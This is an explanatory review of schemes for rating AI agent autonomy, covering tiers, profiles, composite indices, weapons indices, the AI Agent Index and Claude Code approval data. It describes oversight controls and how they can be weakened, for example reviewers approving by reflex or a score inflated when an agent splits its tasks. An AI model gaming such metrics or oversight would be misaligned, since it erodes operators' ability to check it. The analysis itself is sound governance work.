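- Level 2: it uses safe local tools, such as a program that checks a form for missing fields.
- Level 3: it reads outside sources but can't change them.
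- Level 4: it makes outside changes that are cheap to undo, such as drafts.
- Level 5: it makes changes that are costly to undo, such as payments and final submissions.

Autonomy covers whether a person must approve an action, and agency covers whether anyone can undo it. An agent's agency drops from 5 to 4 if it used to update official records and now writes drafts for later confirmation. The two axes are separate, but the recommended designs trade one off against the other. An agent that scans new laws all day and posts briefings can run at high autonomy because it can't alter official records. An agent that can alter them should have a person directing its steps, since nobody else would catch a mistake in time.

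In one worked case, an agent at a public-sector organisation sorts incoming documents and emails each one, with a summary, to the unit responsible. The designers considered having an expert confirm every email, but the classifier became accurate enough that the production version consults an expert only when its confidence is low. The agent's agency level is 4, while its autonomy level is 5 when its confidence is high and 4 when it consults an expert. Recording only the higher autonomy level would leave out the expert's part in the work.

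The agency rating of 4 is debatable. The designers treated the emails as reversible because the staff who receive them can correct a wrong classification. That is reasonable if the harm is delay. But if an email discloses someone's private details to the wrong office, correcting the classification doesn't undo the disclosure. A rater has to say which harm "reversible" refers to.

### Describing a deployment as it changes

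*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) keeps one scale for autonomy and adds a good deal alongside it. The paper is a working draft from MLCommons, a non-profit that builds AI benchmarks. Its autonomy scale has five tiers, each specifying what the agent does and who takes over when it can't continue.

| Tier | What the agent does | Who or what takes over |
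|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads and suggests only | Not applicable, since a person does the work |
| T1 | Helps with single actions that a person starts | The person, continuously |
| T2 | Carries out several steps, with approval for every material action | The person, continuously |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when unsure | The person, when the system asks |
| T4 | Acts within fixed limits without approval | The system, by moving to a tested safe state |

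A further label, U for "unprofiled", is for agents whose limits or fallback nobody has specified.

Six modifiers accompany the tier: how sensitive the agent's data is, whether its actions are reversible, how they affect customers and markets, whether its tools are fixed in advance or chosen as it runs, who is accountable for the whole system, and how many parties it affects. Hsu and colleagues also describe three further axes, and write an agent's full scope as

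S = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

where T is the tier, O is the setting in which the agent should work, A⁺ and A⁻ are the kinds of action it may and may not take, and C is the set of controls around it. They list 12 kinds of action, from reading data to creating other agents, and 55 controls. Only T is an autonomy level. A⁺ and A⁻ are lists, which preserve details that a grade would lose.

Hsu and colleagues give the example of a coding agent at tier T2 that works only on a company's internal software. It may read code, run tests, draft code and propose changes. It may not merge those changes into the main code, deploy them, alter access controls or read secrets. A person approves every merge, the agent's credentials give it as little access as possible, and logs record everything the agent does. The profile expires after a month, or sooner if the model, tools or controls change materially. The example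 doesn't give values for the six modifiers, although Hsu and colleagues intend every profile to state them.

An agent's tier depends partly on how people review its proposals. If the approval logs show that reviewers accept everything by reflex, an agent set up as T2 counts as T3. A company can test for this by mixing harmless but wrong proposals in with the real ones, blocking them before they take effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch. This would detect the consent fatigue that Reid and colleagues describe, which a list of the agent's settings would not reveal.

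A single tier that combines approval and fallback works less well for an agent that is high on one and low on the other, because it can't show both levels. The ten-day research agent recovered from technical failures by itself, as a T4 agent might, but left some decisions to a person, which is closer to T3.

Hsu and colleagues reduce one set of ratings to a single number. For each axis, they rate the strength of the evidence as 1 if it is the company's own account, 2 if it comes from the company's own tests, and 3 if it comes from an independent assessor's tests. The headline number is the lowest of these ratings. They don't score the scope itself. The headline number measures how well someone has checked the profile, so a T4 agent and a T1 agent can have the same one.

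A monthly expiry date allows for changes in the agent, but people's use of it can change too. In *Towards Adaptive Categories*, Engin and Hand (2025) want organisations to keep tracking three dimensions: decision authority (who ultimately decides), process autonomy (how far the system runs without intervention) and accountability (who answers for the outcome). In their example of an AI system for emergency dispatch, human dispatchers make most decisions at first, and everyone knows who is responsible. As the city expands its use, the system does more in real time, and responsibility spreads across dispatchers, developers and city managers.

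They propose watching for four thresholds in particular:

- People can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples.
- People can no longer follow how the system works and have to judge it by its results.
- The system stops merely advising and starts to decide.
- Several systems begin to behave as a group, so checking each one separately is no longer enough.

A system can cross the third threshold without any change to its permissions. If clinicians almost never override a diagnostic tool, it makes the decisions in practice even though it officially only advises. Engin and Hand suggest tracking how often clinicians override such a tool. Suppose they reject 20 of 100 recommendations in the first month and 2 of 100 a year later. They may have stopped thinking about the recommendations, or the tool may have improved. The override rate is the same either way, so the hospital would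 also have to check the accepted recommendations or plant some wrong ones, as Hsu and colleagues propose.

Engin and Hand would keep categories but base them on measurements. Doctors measure height and weight and then apply a cut-off for "overweight", and regulators could likewise measure AI systems first and move the cut-offs as evidence accumulates. Measuring the systems is the hard part. Each dimension would be a small composite index built from several components. Authority, for example, would combine decision rights, power to override and control of resources. Engin and Hand collected no data and leave validated measures to future work.

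### Schemes that end in a ladder or an average

Some authors separate the dimensions and then recombine them. In software engineering, Osmani (2026) objects in *Agentic Autonomy Levels* to a popular single scale because it mixes up how independently one agent works with how many agents a person can coordinate. Osmani calls these agency and orchestration and grades each as low, mid or high. An agent with low agency suggests changes and waits, while one with high agency works towards a goal by trying different approaches. Low orchestration means one agent, and high orchestration means a managing agent that hands out work from a queue and calls a person only when something goes wrong.

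Two axes with three grades each give nine combinations, but Osmani arranges them as a ladder of six levels. Levels 0 to 3 cover a single agent, from suggestions to goal-driven work. Level 4 covers several agents working in parallel, and level 5 is the managed queue. Osmani justifies the single ladder by arguing that orchestration matters only near the top, so the level captures both axes.

That is true only of people who move through the levels in this order. Suppose an engineer runs ten agents in parallel, and each one only suggests changes and waits. This work belongs at level 4, while a single agent that pursues a goal alone for hours is at level 3, even though it is much more independent than any of the ten. Osmani warns about a similar case, in which dozens of agents run at once but a person coordinates every dependency by hand. The essay lists useful measures, such as the average time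 between interventions and the share of actions approved automatically, but has no data on them.

*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) goes further and averages the ratings. It rates seven dimensions, including memory across sessions, social behaviour and goal formation, from 0 to 5. Each dimension gets one rating for when the system is working with a user and another for when it is idle, and the two sets are averaged separately. To rate 4 or more when idle, a system must still do something after a tester removes every schedule, prompt and outside event. Work on a schedule gets only a 2. The idle ratings therefore record whether an agent ever starts work that nobody asked for, which most of the other schemes leave out.

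Claude Code, with the model Sonnet 4.6, averaged 2.29 in use and 0.57 when idle. ChatGPT, with GPT-5.5 Pro, averaged 1.57 and 0.86. Claude Code is more autonomous in use and ChatGPT is more autonomous when idle, so the two averages rank the products in opposite orders. The idle difference is small, since ChatGPT scored only one point higher for memory and one point higher for social behaviour.

The ratings warrant caution. Presgraves rated all six systems alone and developed the one with the highest averages, a companion program called Airi. Airi's ratings are based on about eleven months of use, while those for the other five are based mainly on public documentation.

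### Which dimensions the schemes leave out

This table shows how far each of the seven schemes covers the five dimensions used here. "Partly" means that a scheme mixes the dimension with something else or covers it only at some levels.

| Scheme | Action scope | Permissions | Duration without check-in | Goal latitude | Fallback responsibility | Ends in a total? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
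| Zheng and colleagues | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| Hsu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Engin and Hand | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| Osmani | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes, six levels |
| Presgraves | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | Yes, two averages |

None of the seven rates duration as a separate dimension. Hsu and colleagues include limits on time and number of steps among their 55 controls, and Osmani lists the time between interventions as something to measure. If a team raised its coding agent's run limit from one hour to eight and changed nothing else, the agent could do eight times as much damage before its next review, but its ratings from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would stay the same. Its position in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* would also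 stay the same, because the user's role and the agent's tools would not change. Its tier under Hsu and colleagues' scheme would not change either, but the list of controls would include the new limit.

Fallback responsibility is clear only in the tiers of Hsu and colleagues. Engin and Hand's accountability is related but different, because a city manager may have to answer for a dispatch system's mistakes without being the person who notices a failure and takes over.

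A profile with several dimensions may therefore still lack the one a reader needs. Most of the omissions have a reason. For example, Zheng and colleagues wanted levels that lawyers and risk staff could apply, and Presgraves wanted to measure behaviour that no user had started. But a company using one of these schemes to decide how often to check on its agents would have to add the missing dimension itself.

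### Whether different raters agree

A profile is useful for comparing agents only if its ratings don't depend heavily on who assigns them. None of the seven schemes in the table comes with a test of this. The nearest evidence is from another scheme, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, for which Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) rated agents by reading their code without running them.

Three researchers rated ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents. They gave each application a low, middle or high grade on five attributes: the actions it can take, the environment it runs in, how its agents interact, how often it consults a person, and how easily people can see what it is doing. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by luck:

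kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

| Attribute | Kappa |
|---|---|
| How agents interact | 0.67 |
| Consulting a person | 0.65 |
| Environment | 0.60 |
| Visibility to people | 0.47 |
| Actions | 0.30 |
| All five together | 0.64 |

Agreement was moderately good overall but poor for actions. Cihon and colleagues explain that developers can add their own tools or use other frameworks, so AutoGen's settings don't show everything an application can do. They also found it hard to decide when a log that helps developers also gives users real visibility.

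The researchers may have disagreed about actions less often than the low kappa suggests. In the final grades, which they agreed on together, eight of the ten applications were high on actions and two were in the middle. If their separate grades were spread similarly, two researchers would match by chance 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and a kappa of 0.30 would mean they matched about 78% of the time. For how agents interact, the final grades were two low, five middle and three high. Chance agreement would be only 38%, and a kappa of 0.67 would mean they matched about 80% of the time. On this estimate, the researchers matched almost equally often on both attributes. However, they were poor at picking out the few applications that were unusual on actions, which are the ones a rating needs to distinguish.

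Cihon and colleagues call the work a pilot, and ten applications from one framework are too few for firm conclusions. They also left out how specific an agent's goals are and what happens when it fails, because these depend on the model and the deployment. Their test therefore provides no evidence about goal latitude or fallback responsibility.

Using a single scale doesn't guarantee that raters will agree. For *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), researchers sorted software developers' written answers about acceptable AI autonomy into five levels and reached a weighted kappa of 0.94, where the weighting penalises larger disagreements more. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), AI experts rated how much human involvement work tasks would need, and their agreement was only 0.51 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure. On both measures, 1 is perfect agreement. Neither group rated agents, and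 the measures differ, so these results can't show whether a single level or a profile is more reliable.

A direct comparison would have several people rate the same agents both on a single scale and with a multi-dimensional profile. Hsu and colleagues plan to do part of this by having reviewers classify a shared set of example deployments. They will count their vocabulary as a success if two institutions describe the same deployment in the same words.

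## What is lost when several dimensions become one number?

A company that has rated each of its agents on several dimensions may still want a single number, so that it can sort the agents or set one limit for all of them. A composite index computes that number from the ratings. How much it leaves out depends on how often the agent rated more autonomous on one dimension is also rated more autonomous on the others.

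### When one profile is higher than another

One profile dominates another if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. An agent with wider access and longer runs than another, and equal ratings otherwise, is more autonomous whichever dimension matters most. Two different profiles are incomparable if neither dominates the other, and ranking them requires a judgement about which dimensions matter more.

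Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated four systems on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. One system dominates another if it rates at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Of the six possible pairs of systems, three can be ordered this way: Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools dominates both AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5, and Waymo's robotaxi dominates AlphaGo. The other three pairs are incomparable because each system rates higher than the other on at least one dimension. AlphaGo rates higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy but lower on everything else. Waymo rates higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on everything except generality, where it rates lower. Waymo also rates higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy, the same on goal complexity, and lower on generality.

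Adding up the ratings orders all six pairs of systems, with Waymo at 14, Claude at 13, ChatGPT-3.5 at 10 and AlphaGo at 7. Waymo leads Claude only if generality counts less than twice as much as each other dimension. If it counts three times as much, Claude leads 19 to 18.

The choice of dimensions also affects which systems can be ranked. Generality, the range of tasks a system can do, is arguably not part of autonomy. Without it, Waymo dominates the other three systems, and only one of the six pairs, AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5, remains incomparable.

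### Counting the incomparable pairs

Suppose a rater gives each of the five dimensions used here (action scope, permissions, duration without check-in, goal latitude and fallback responsibility) a grade of 0, 1, 2 or 3. There are then 4⁵ = 1,024 possible profiles and 1,024 × 1,023 / 2 = 523,776 pairs of different profiles.

On one dimension, two agents can have 16 combinations of grades, and in 10 of these the second agent's grade is at least as high as the first's. Across five dimensions, the second agent is therefore at least as high on all of them in 10⁵ = 100,000 cases. The two profiles are identical in 1,024 of those cases, and the second dominates the first in the other 98,976. Dominance can therefore order 19% of all pairs of different profiles, and the remaining 81% are incomparable.

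The share rises quickly with the number of dimensions. It is 30% with two dimensions, 54% with three and 70% with four.

A chain is a series of profiles in which each one dominates the one before. Each step up a chain raises the total by at least 1, and totals run from 0 to 15, so a chain can have at most 16 profiles. A scale that follows a chain therefore describes at most 16 of the 1,024 profiles exactly.

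Adding the grades covers every profile, but it gives many different profiles the same total. The most common totals are 7 and 8, with 155 profiles each. For a total of 7, there are 330 ways to share seven points among five dimensions with no limit per dimension. Some of these give a dimension four or more points, which the scale doesn't allow. There are five choices for that dimension and, once it has four points, 35 ways to share the other three among all five dimensions, so 5 × 35 = 175 cases must be removed. None of these is counted twice, because two dimensions over the limit would need at least eight points. This leaves 330 − 175 = 155.

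None of these 155 profiles dominates another, because they all total 7 and a dominating profile would have a higher total. One describes an agent that has full access to a company's systems and doesn't need approval (3 and 3), is reviewed fairly often (1), has a fixed goal (0) and has a person on call to handle failures (0). Another describes an agent that can reach only one folder and asks before every step (0 and 0), is reviewed equally often (1), but chooses its own goals and recovers from its own failures (3 and 3).

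The 81% figure counts every profile equally, including those of agents that nobody would build. If real agents that rate higher on one dimension also tend to rate higher on the others, far fewer pairs of real agents will be incomparable.

### Adding ranks within one dimension

A profile can already contain a composite index. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade efficacy by combining an agent's impact with its type of environment, which is "mediated" if the agent acts only through people.

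| Impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Three different combinations have an efficacy of 3. Respective examples might be a robot that can only open and close a single valve, an adviser whose recommendations lead people to make lasting changes, and a program that controls everything inside a video game.

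Below the top row, each grade is the rank of the impact plus the rank of the environment, minus 1. Adding the ranks assumes that a step from a simulated to a mediated environment counts the same as a step from constrained to intermediate impact. If the environment's rank counts double, the valve robot scores highest, followed by the adviser and then the game program, but this order reverses if the impact's rank counts double instead. Both weightings are consistent with the two rankings that the table started from.

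The top row follows a different rule. An agent that can only observe scores 0 in all three environments, so gaining a little ability to act raises its grade by 1 in a simulation and by 3 in the physical world. That seems sensible, but it means the ranks are no longer simply added. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the grades as heuristics and accept that some uses may need different weights for the environments.

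### Six ways to combine the ratings

Two hypothetical agents are rated from 0 to 3 on each of the five dimensions. A research agent runs in a simulation and can't affect anything outside it, so its action scope is rated 0. It is rated 3 on the other four dimensions because it never asks for approval, works for days, chooses its own questions and recovers from its own failures. An office agent is rated 2 on all five. The profiles are incomparable because each agent is rated higher than the other on at least one dimension, and common ways of combining the ratings give different answers about which agent is more autonomous.

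| Rule | Sealed agent | Office agent | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 12 | 10 | Sealed |
| Weighted sum, with scope counted three times | 12 | 14 | Office |
| Product | 0 | 32 | Office |
| Maximum | 3 | 2 | Sealed |
| Minimum | 0 | 2 | Office |
| Threshold: at least 2 on both scope and permissions | Fails | Passes | Office |

A sum allows compensation, in which a low rating on one dimension offsets a high rating on another. The sealed agent is two grades lower than the office agent on scope but makes up for it by being one grade higher on each of the other four dimensions. Compensation also lets a team get around a limit. If a company caps its agents' totals at 7, a team can raise an agent's access by one grade by lowering its running time by one grade, even though shorter runs may do nothing to contain the new access.

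If scope has triple weight, one grade of scope offsets three grades of duration. The two agents tie if scope has double weight, the sealed agent leads if it has less, and the office agent leads if it has more. Choosing a weight therefore means claiming how much of one dimension makes up for how much of another, which is more specific than calling scope "important".

The ranking can also change when the weights stay equal. Because the grades are ordinal, a rater who thinks the step from no freedom to some freedom is much larger than the later ones could relabel 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 0, 4, 5 and 6 without changing their order. The sealed agent's sum then becomes 24 and the office agent's becomes 25, which reverses the ranking.

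A product is even more sensitive to labels. If the grades run from 1 to 4 instead of 0 to 3, the sealed agent's product is 1 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 and the office agent's is 3⁵ = 243, so the sealed agent now comes first. A product makes sense when a true zero on one dimension cancels the others. For example, an agent with no access to anything cannot do damage however long it runs. But the lowest grade on an ordinal scale often means "very little" instead of "none".

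The maximum and minimum don't allow compensation, and relabelling doesn't affect them if every dimension gets the same new labels. But they assume that a 3 for scope is comparable to a 3 for duration. They also ignore most of the profile, so an agent with one 3 and four 0s has the same maximum as an agent with 3 on everything. The maximum suits cases where any one high rating is reason enough for a review, and the minimum suits those where the weakest part limits the whole.

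A threshold rule requires the least from the ratings because it uses only the order of the grades within each dimension. If the labels change, the cut-off changes with them and the same agents pass. However, the rule only sorts agents into groups. If the only cut-off on scope is 2, an agent that goes from 1 to 2 may change groups, but going from 2 to 3 has no effect.

None of the six rules ranks a dominated profile above the one that dominates it, though some rank the two equally. The rules can give opposite rankings only for incomparable pairs, so the choice of rule matters most for a company whose agents have very different profiles.

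### When a single scale loses nothing

In 1944 the sociologist Louis Guttman described a condition under which one number preserves everything in a set of yes-or-no answers. The properties must be cumulative, so that anything with a later property also has all the earlier ones. For example, anyone who can lift 50 kg can also lift 40 kg and 30 kg, so if we know that someone can lift exactly two of these weights, we know they are the 30 and the 40.

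Five yes-or-no properties have 32 possible patterns. Only six are cumulative, meaning that, in a fixed order, each property is present only if all the earlier ones are. When properties have more than two grades, the equivalent condition is that each profile in use has its own level and that, of any two profiles, one is rated at least as high as the other on every property. Every reasonable way of adding up the ratings then gives the same order, so nobody has to choose weights.

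SAE's levels of driving automation come close to meeting Guttman's condition. They can be written as five properties:

| Property of the driving system | Lowest level that requires it |
|---|---|
| Controls steering or speed | 1 |
| Controls both | 2 |
| Does all the driving under its set conditions, including watching the road | 3 |
| Needs no person to take over | 4 |
| Works in all conditions in which people can drive | 5 |

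Each level requires everything the lower levels require. Part of this follows from logic, since a system that does all the driving must control both steering and speed, and one that doesn't need a person to take over must do all the driving.

The last property doesn't fit as well. Suppose one system steers and controls speed on any road while a driver supervises, and another drives a shuttle along a single route with nobody on board. The supervised system is at level 2 and the shuttle at level 4, though the supervised system works in far more places. If range of conditions counts as a dimension, neither system ranks above the other. Level 1 also groups systems that only steer with systems that only control speed, and neither type ranks above the other. From level 2 upwards, the SAE levels therefore show who does what in the driving, but lose most of the information about where the system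 works.

AI agents fail the condition more clearly. Two properties can't both be steps on a cumulative scale if one agent has only the first and another has only the second. "Can reach the network" and "never needs approval" are two such properties. Claude Code in Manual mode can reach the network but has to ask first. If a user of OpenAI's Codex turns off approval requests and keeps the default sandbox, Codex never asks but can't reach the network.

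A company could still make its own agents meet the condition. It might always widen an agent's access first, then remove approvals, then allow longer runs. As long as every team followed that order, anyone could tell from a single level exactly which freedoms an agent had. But going from the lowest of the 1,024 profiles to the highest, one grade at a time, takes 15 steps, three on each dimension, and these steps can come in 15! / (3!)⁵ = 168,168,000 orders. Two companies that each chose a sensible order could therefore use the same level for different profiles.

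A scale's author can also try to make it cumulative by defining each grade to include the ones below it. The top grade for goal complexity in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel requires an agent to do everything in the lower grades and generate its own goals. This guarantees the order but leaves some agents without a suitable grade. For example, a simple program that generates its own goals but can't break a complex goal into parts doesn't qualify for the top grade, and the lower grades don't cover generating goals.

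Presgraves gives each level of the Autonomous Agency Scale its own test and assigns a system the highest level whose test it passes. This loses no information only if a system that passes one test also passes the tests for all lower levels. Some of the tests don't meet this condition. For self-awareness, a system passes level 1 if it has no internal model of its abilities and level 3 if it models its current state accurately, so a system that passes level 3 must fail level 1. For cognitive autonomy, level 2 requires a system to work on a schedule or by a fixed rule, and level 3 requires it to start work when something in its environment changes. A system could easily respond to such changes without ever running on a schedule.

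### Composite indices for weapons

Statisticians have long built indices that rank countries on things like competitiveness. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, divides the work into steps. Builders begin with a theory of what the index measures, examine how the ratings relate to each other, and put them on a common scale. They then choose the weights and a rule for combining the ratings, and test how much these choices affect the results. Finally, they return to the separate ratings and check how the index relates to other variables. As its running example, the handbook ranks countries by technological achievement under several weighting methods and several combination rules.

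Heather Roff's work on weapons used three indices rather than a single number. *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016) reports that Roff collected public data on 284 systems from major manufacturers in five leading arms-exporting countries and recorded which capabilities each system had. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control* (Roff and Moyes, 2017) describes how these capabilities were combined into the indices. Self-mobility covers movement, persistence, navigation and homing. Self-direction is mostly about finding, ranking and acquiring targets. Self-determination covers the decision to attack, automatic sharing of information, planning, changing goals and learning.

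According to Conn, most "smart" weapons had high self-mobility and self-direction, but few if any had self-determination. Scoring the three separately preserves this main finding. A single overall score would have put a weapon that moves and finds targets well somewhere in the middle, which could suggest that it had a moderate ability to set its own goals.

Within each index, a high score on one part can still offset a low score on another, because the index is a weighted sum scaled to a maximum of 1. Roff and Moyes give no weights in their presentation. If the five parts of self-determination counted equally, a weapon that only shares information automatically and one that only decides for itself when to attack would both score 0.2, though most people worried about autonomous weapons would want to tell them apart.

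In *First Steps towards a Multidimensional Autonomy Risk Assessment (MARA) in Weapons Systems*, Dickow, Dahlmann and colleagues (2015) rated 11 cases on 14 characteristics, including range, speed, kill radius, sensors and how little control a person has. They combined each case's ratings into one number, meant to reflect risk from both autonomy and military power. The formula adds all the ratings, then adds three of them again with a weight n. Those three are lack of human control, ability to navigate, and ability to interpret a mission.

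The antipersonnel landmine shows how much is lost in the total. It had the highest possible rating for lack of human control, 10, because nobody can control it once it is in place. But it had the lowest total, 42 out of a possible 170, because it doesn't move and has one simple sensor. Dickow and colleagues point out that the low total doesn't make it harmless.

The choice of weights also matters. Harpy is a drone that circles until it detects a radar and then crashes into it, while the Eurofighter is a fighter jet with a pilot on board.

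| Weapon | Rating for lack of human control | Total with n = 1 | Total with n = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 9 | 80 | 95 |
| Eurofighter | 1 | 83 | 90 |

Dickow and colleagues reported results for n = 1, which puts the piloted Eurofighter ahead of the drone, but n = 2 reverses the order. They included the Eurofighter only to test the method and warned against reading much into its score. But they also defend the index partly on the grounds that its ranking looks plausible, which is no reason to prefer either value of n if people find both rankings plausible.

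Every characteristic is also rated on the same scale of 1 to 10. The ratings for how long a weapon can operate run from under a minute to over ten years, so one step on that scale can't represent a fixed amount of time. Adding the ratings together assumes that a step in operating time is worth the same as a step in speed or kill radius. Dickow and colleagues acknowledge that using the same range for every characteristic already amounts to a choice of weights.

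### Composite indices for AI agents

Presgraves warns that the averages in the Autonomous Agency Scale are less precise than they look, because they assume equal gaps between levels and equal weights for all seven dimensions. In the published ratings, however, these assumptions have little effect on the ranking of the six systems in use. In 12 of the 15 pairs, one system rates at least as high as the other on every dimension and higher on at least one. Another pair, the agents Hermes and Manus, has identical ratings. Any average with positive weights would rank these 13 pairs the same way.

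Only two pairs could change order if the dimensions were weighted differently. Claude Code scores 1 for keeping memory and identity across sessions, while Siri and ChatGPT score 2, but it equals or beats them on every other dimension. Siri would overtake Claude Code only if this dimension counted more than five times as much as each of the others, and ChatGPT only if it counted more than six times as much. The average is therefore fairly safe for ranking these systems in use, but it doesn't show why one ranks above another.

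When the ratings for idle time are included, dominance orders ten of the 15 pairs and leaves five incomparable. By not merging the two averages, Presgraves avoids having to weigh activity during a task against activity between tasks. Six systems rated by one person can't show how common incomparable profiles are, but they show that the 81% figure for all possible profiles need not apply to a particular group of agents.

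Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, avoid ordinal grades by counting events. Their framework for AI agents in supply chains uses two proportions. The initiative rate (IR) is the share of tasks that the agent created itself, and the consultation rate (CR) is the share for which it consulted someone else. The autonomy score is

score = w₁ × IR + w₂ × (1 − CR)

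where the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1 and users choose them to suit the setting. Collaboration, in which people and agents share a task, is one of the framework's three kinds of interaction but doesn't enter the score.

Proportions have equal steps and a true zero, so the relabelling problem disappears, but a high score on one dimension can still offset a low score on another. With equal weights, an agent that creates 90% of its tasks and consults on 50% scores 0.7, and so does one that creates 50% and consults on 10%. If w₁, the weight on task creation, is 0.7, the first agent scores 0.78 and the second 0.62. These scores swap if w₁ is 0.3.

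The score also depends on how finely an agent divides its work. Suppose a user assigns three tasks, and the agent adds three of its own and consults the user three times. The initiative and consultation rates are both 0.5, so the score is 0.5. If the agent splits its own three tasks into 27 smaller ones and still consults three times, there are 30 tasks. The initiative rate rises to 0.9, the consultation rate falls to 0.1, and the score rises to 0.9, although the user has as much say as before. A company comparing two agents would first have to make sure that they count tasks the same way.

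Trumpler and colleagues did make one of the checks on the OECD's list, testing how the score relates to another variable. They ran 240 games of a simulated beer supply chain, in which AI agents playing a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer order stock from one another. Different prompts told the agents to rely on the user more or less. An increase of 0.1 in the distributor's autonomy score was associated with costs about €21 lower, while the same increase for the retailer was associated with costs about €7 higher. The factory's and wholesaler's scores had no statistically significant relationship with costs.

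Trumpler and colleagues conclude that autonomy is separate from performance and that its best level depends on an agent's place in the chain. But their simulated user approved every request, so consulting the user could never correct a bad order. They also related costs to the combined score, which can't show whether costs depend on how many tasks an agent creates, how often it consults, or both.

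## Do the dimensions rise together in agents now in use?

Operators can usually change an agent's access limits, approval rules and time limits separately, but they may still tend to loosen them together. If agents with wide access also needed few approvals, ran for days and recovered from their own failures, these dimensions would come close to forming a cumulative scale, on which each level includes everything below it, and a single number would lose little information.

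The correlation would have to be high, though. Suppose raters score agents on five dimensions so finely that ties are rare. If the dimensions are unrelated, one of two randomly chosen agents is higher on all five in only 2 of 32 cases, or 6%. (The 19% calculated earlier was higher because grades from 0 to 3 produce many ties.)

Suppose each score is the sum of two equally variable parts, one common to all of an agent's scores and one specific to the dimension. Any two dimensions then have a correlation of 0.5. The first agent in a pair is higher on all five dimensions when its lead in the common part exceeds each of its five deficits in the specific parts. The lead and the deficits all have the same distribution, so the lead is the largest of the six one time in six. The second agent is higher on all five equally often, so one pair in three is comparable. With a correlation of 0.9 and normally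 distributed scores, about 70% of pairs are comparable, and most of the others are close enough that their order matters little.

### Thirty products in the AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Twelve were chat applications with tools, five were browser agents, and 13 were enterprise platforms on which companies set up agents to automate office work. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each product using public sources and developers' corrections, but did not test how the agents behaved.

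Most products received a range of autonomy levels on the scale of Feng and colleagues, which is based on five user roles, from operator (1) to observer (5). Chat assistants that stop after each turn were rated 1 to 3, but a "deep research" mode in the same product could be rated 3 to 5. Browser agents were rated 4 to 5. Enterprise platforms received one rating for design, when a person sets up the agent with some AI help, and a higher one for deployment, when a new email or database change can start the agent with nobody involved.

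Three products that Staufer and colleagues describe in detail show how the levels relate to access and approval:

| Product | Autonomy level | Where it acts | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | 2–4 | Websites, from a hosted virtual computer | Needed for sensitive steps such as checkout |
| Perplexity Comet | 4–5 | Websites, from the user's browser | Proceeds alone once started |
| HubSpot Breeze | 1–3 in design, 5 when deployed with automatic triggers | Mainly a company's own databases and tools | Needed by default, but automatically triggered agents can run without it |

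A deployed Breeze agent has a higher autonomy level than ChatGPT Agent but a narrower action scope, because it works mostly inside one company's systems. Comet is high on both. Across the index, a high level sometimes comes with a broad scope and sometimes with a narrow one. Browser agents have high levels and access to the web, and several ask for approval only at risky steps such as logins and payments. Command-line agents can edit files and run terminal commands, but some require explicit confirmation for both. Enterprise agents tend to have more limited actions but often run at levels 3 to 5 once deployed.

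To correlate these levels with something else, an analyst first has to reduce each product's range to one value. Breeze ranks above ChatGPT Agent if that value is the highest level (5 against 4), but below it if the value is the lowest (1 against 2). Analysts should therefore compare deployments, such as one company's Breeze agent with its particular triggers and approval rules, instead of whole products.

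The index also covers oversight. Twenty of the 30 products have a documented way to pause or stop the agent, while four that run autonomously have none documented. Ten provide detailed records of the agent's actions and reasoning, and nine have a documented sandbox or similar isolation. But the entries are short descriptions, averaging 14 words, so someone would have to grade them before calculating a correlation. Of the 1,350 entries, 227 are blank because the researchers found no public information.

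The choice of products could also hide a correlation. To enter the index, an agent had to reach at least level 2, be able to change things on a computer, pursue high-level goals and handle a variety of tasks. These requirements exclude systems that are low on everything. If the dimensions rise together mainly when moving from simple chatbots to agents, a sample of only agents will show a weaker relationship.

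### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Documentation shows how an agent can run, but not how people run it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses Claude Code sessions and 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's programming interface. It treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, which depends on the model's behaviour, the product's design and how the user supervises the agent.

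In Claude Code, two indicators changed as users gained experience:

| Indicator | Newer users | Experienced users | Apparent change in autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% | Up |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% | Down |

A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Automatic approval expands Claude's permissions, while an interruption ends the turn early and so reduces the time Claude works alone. Combining both in a single score means weighing one change against the other.

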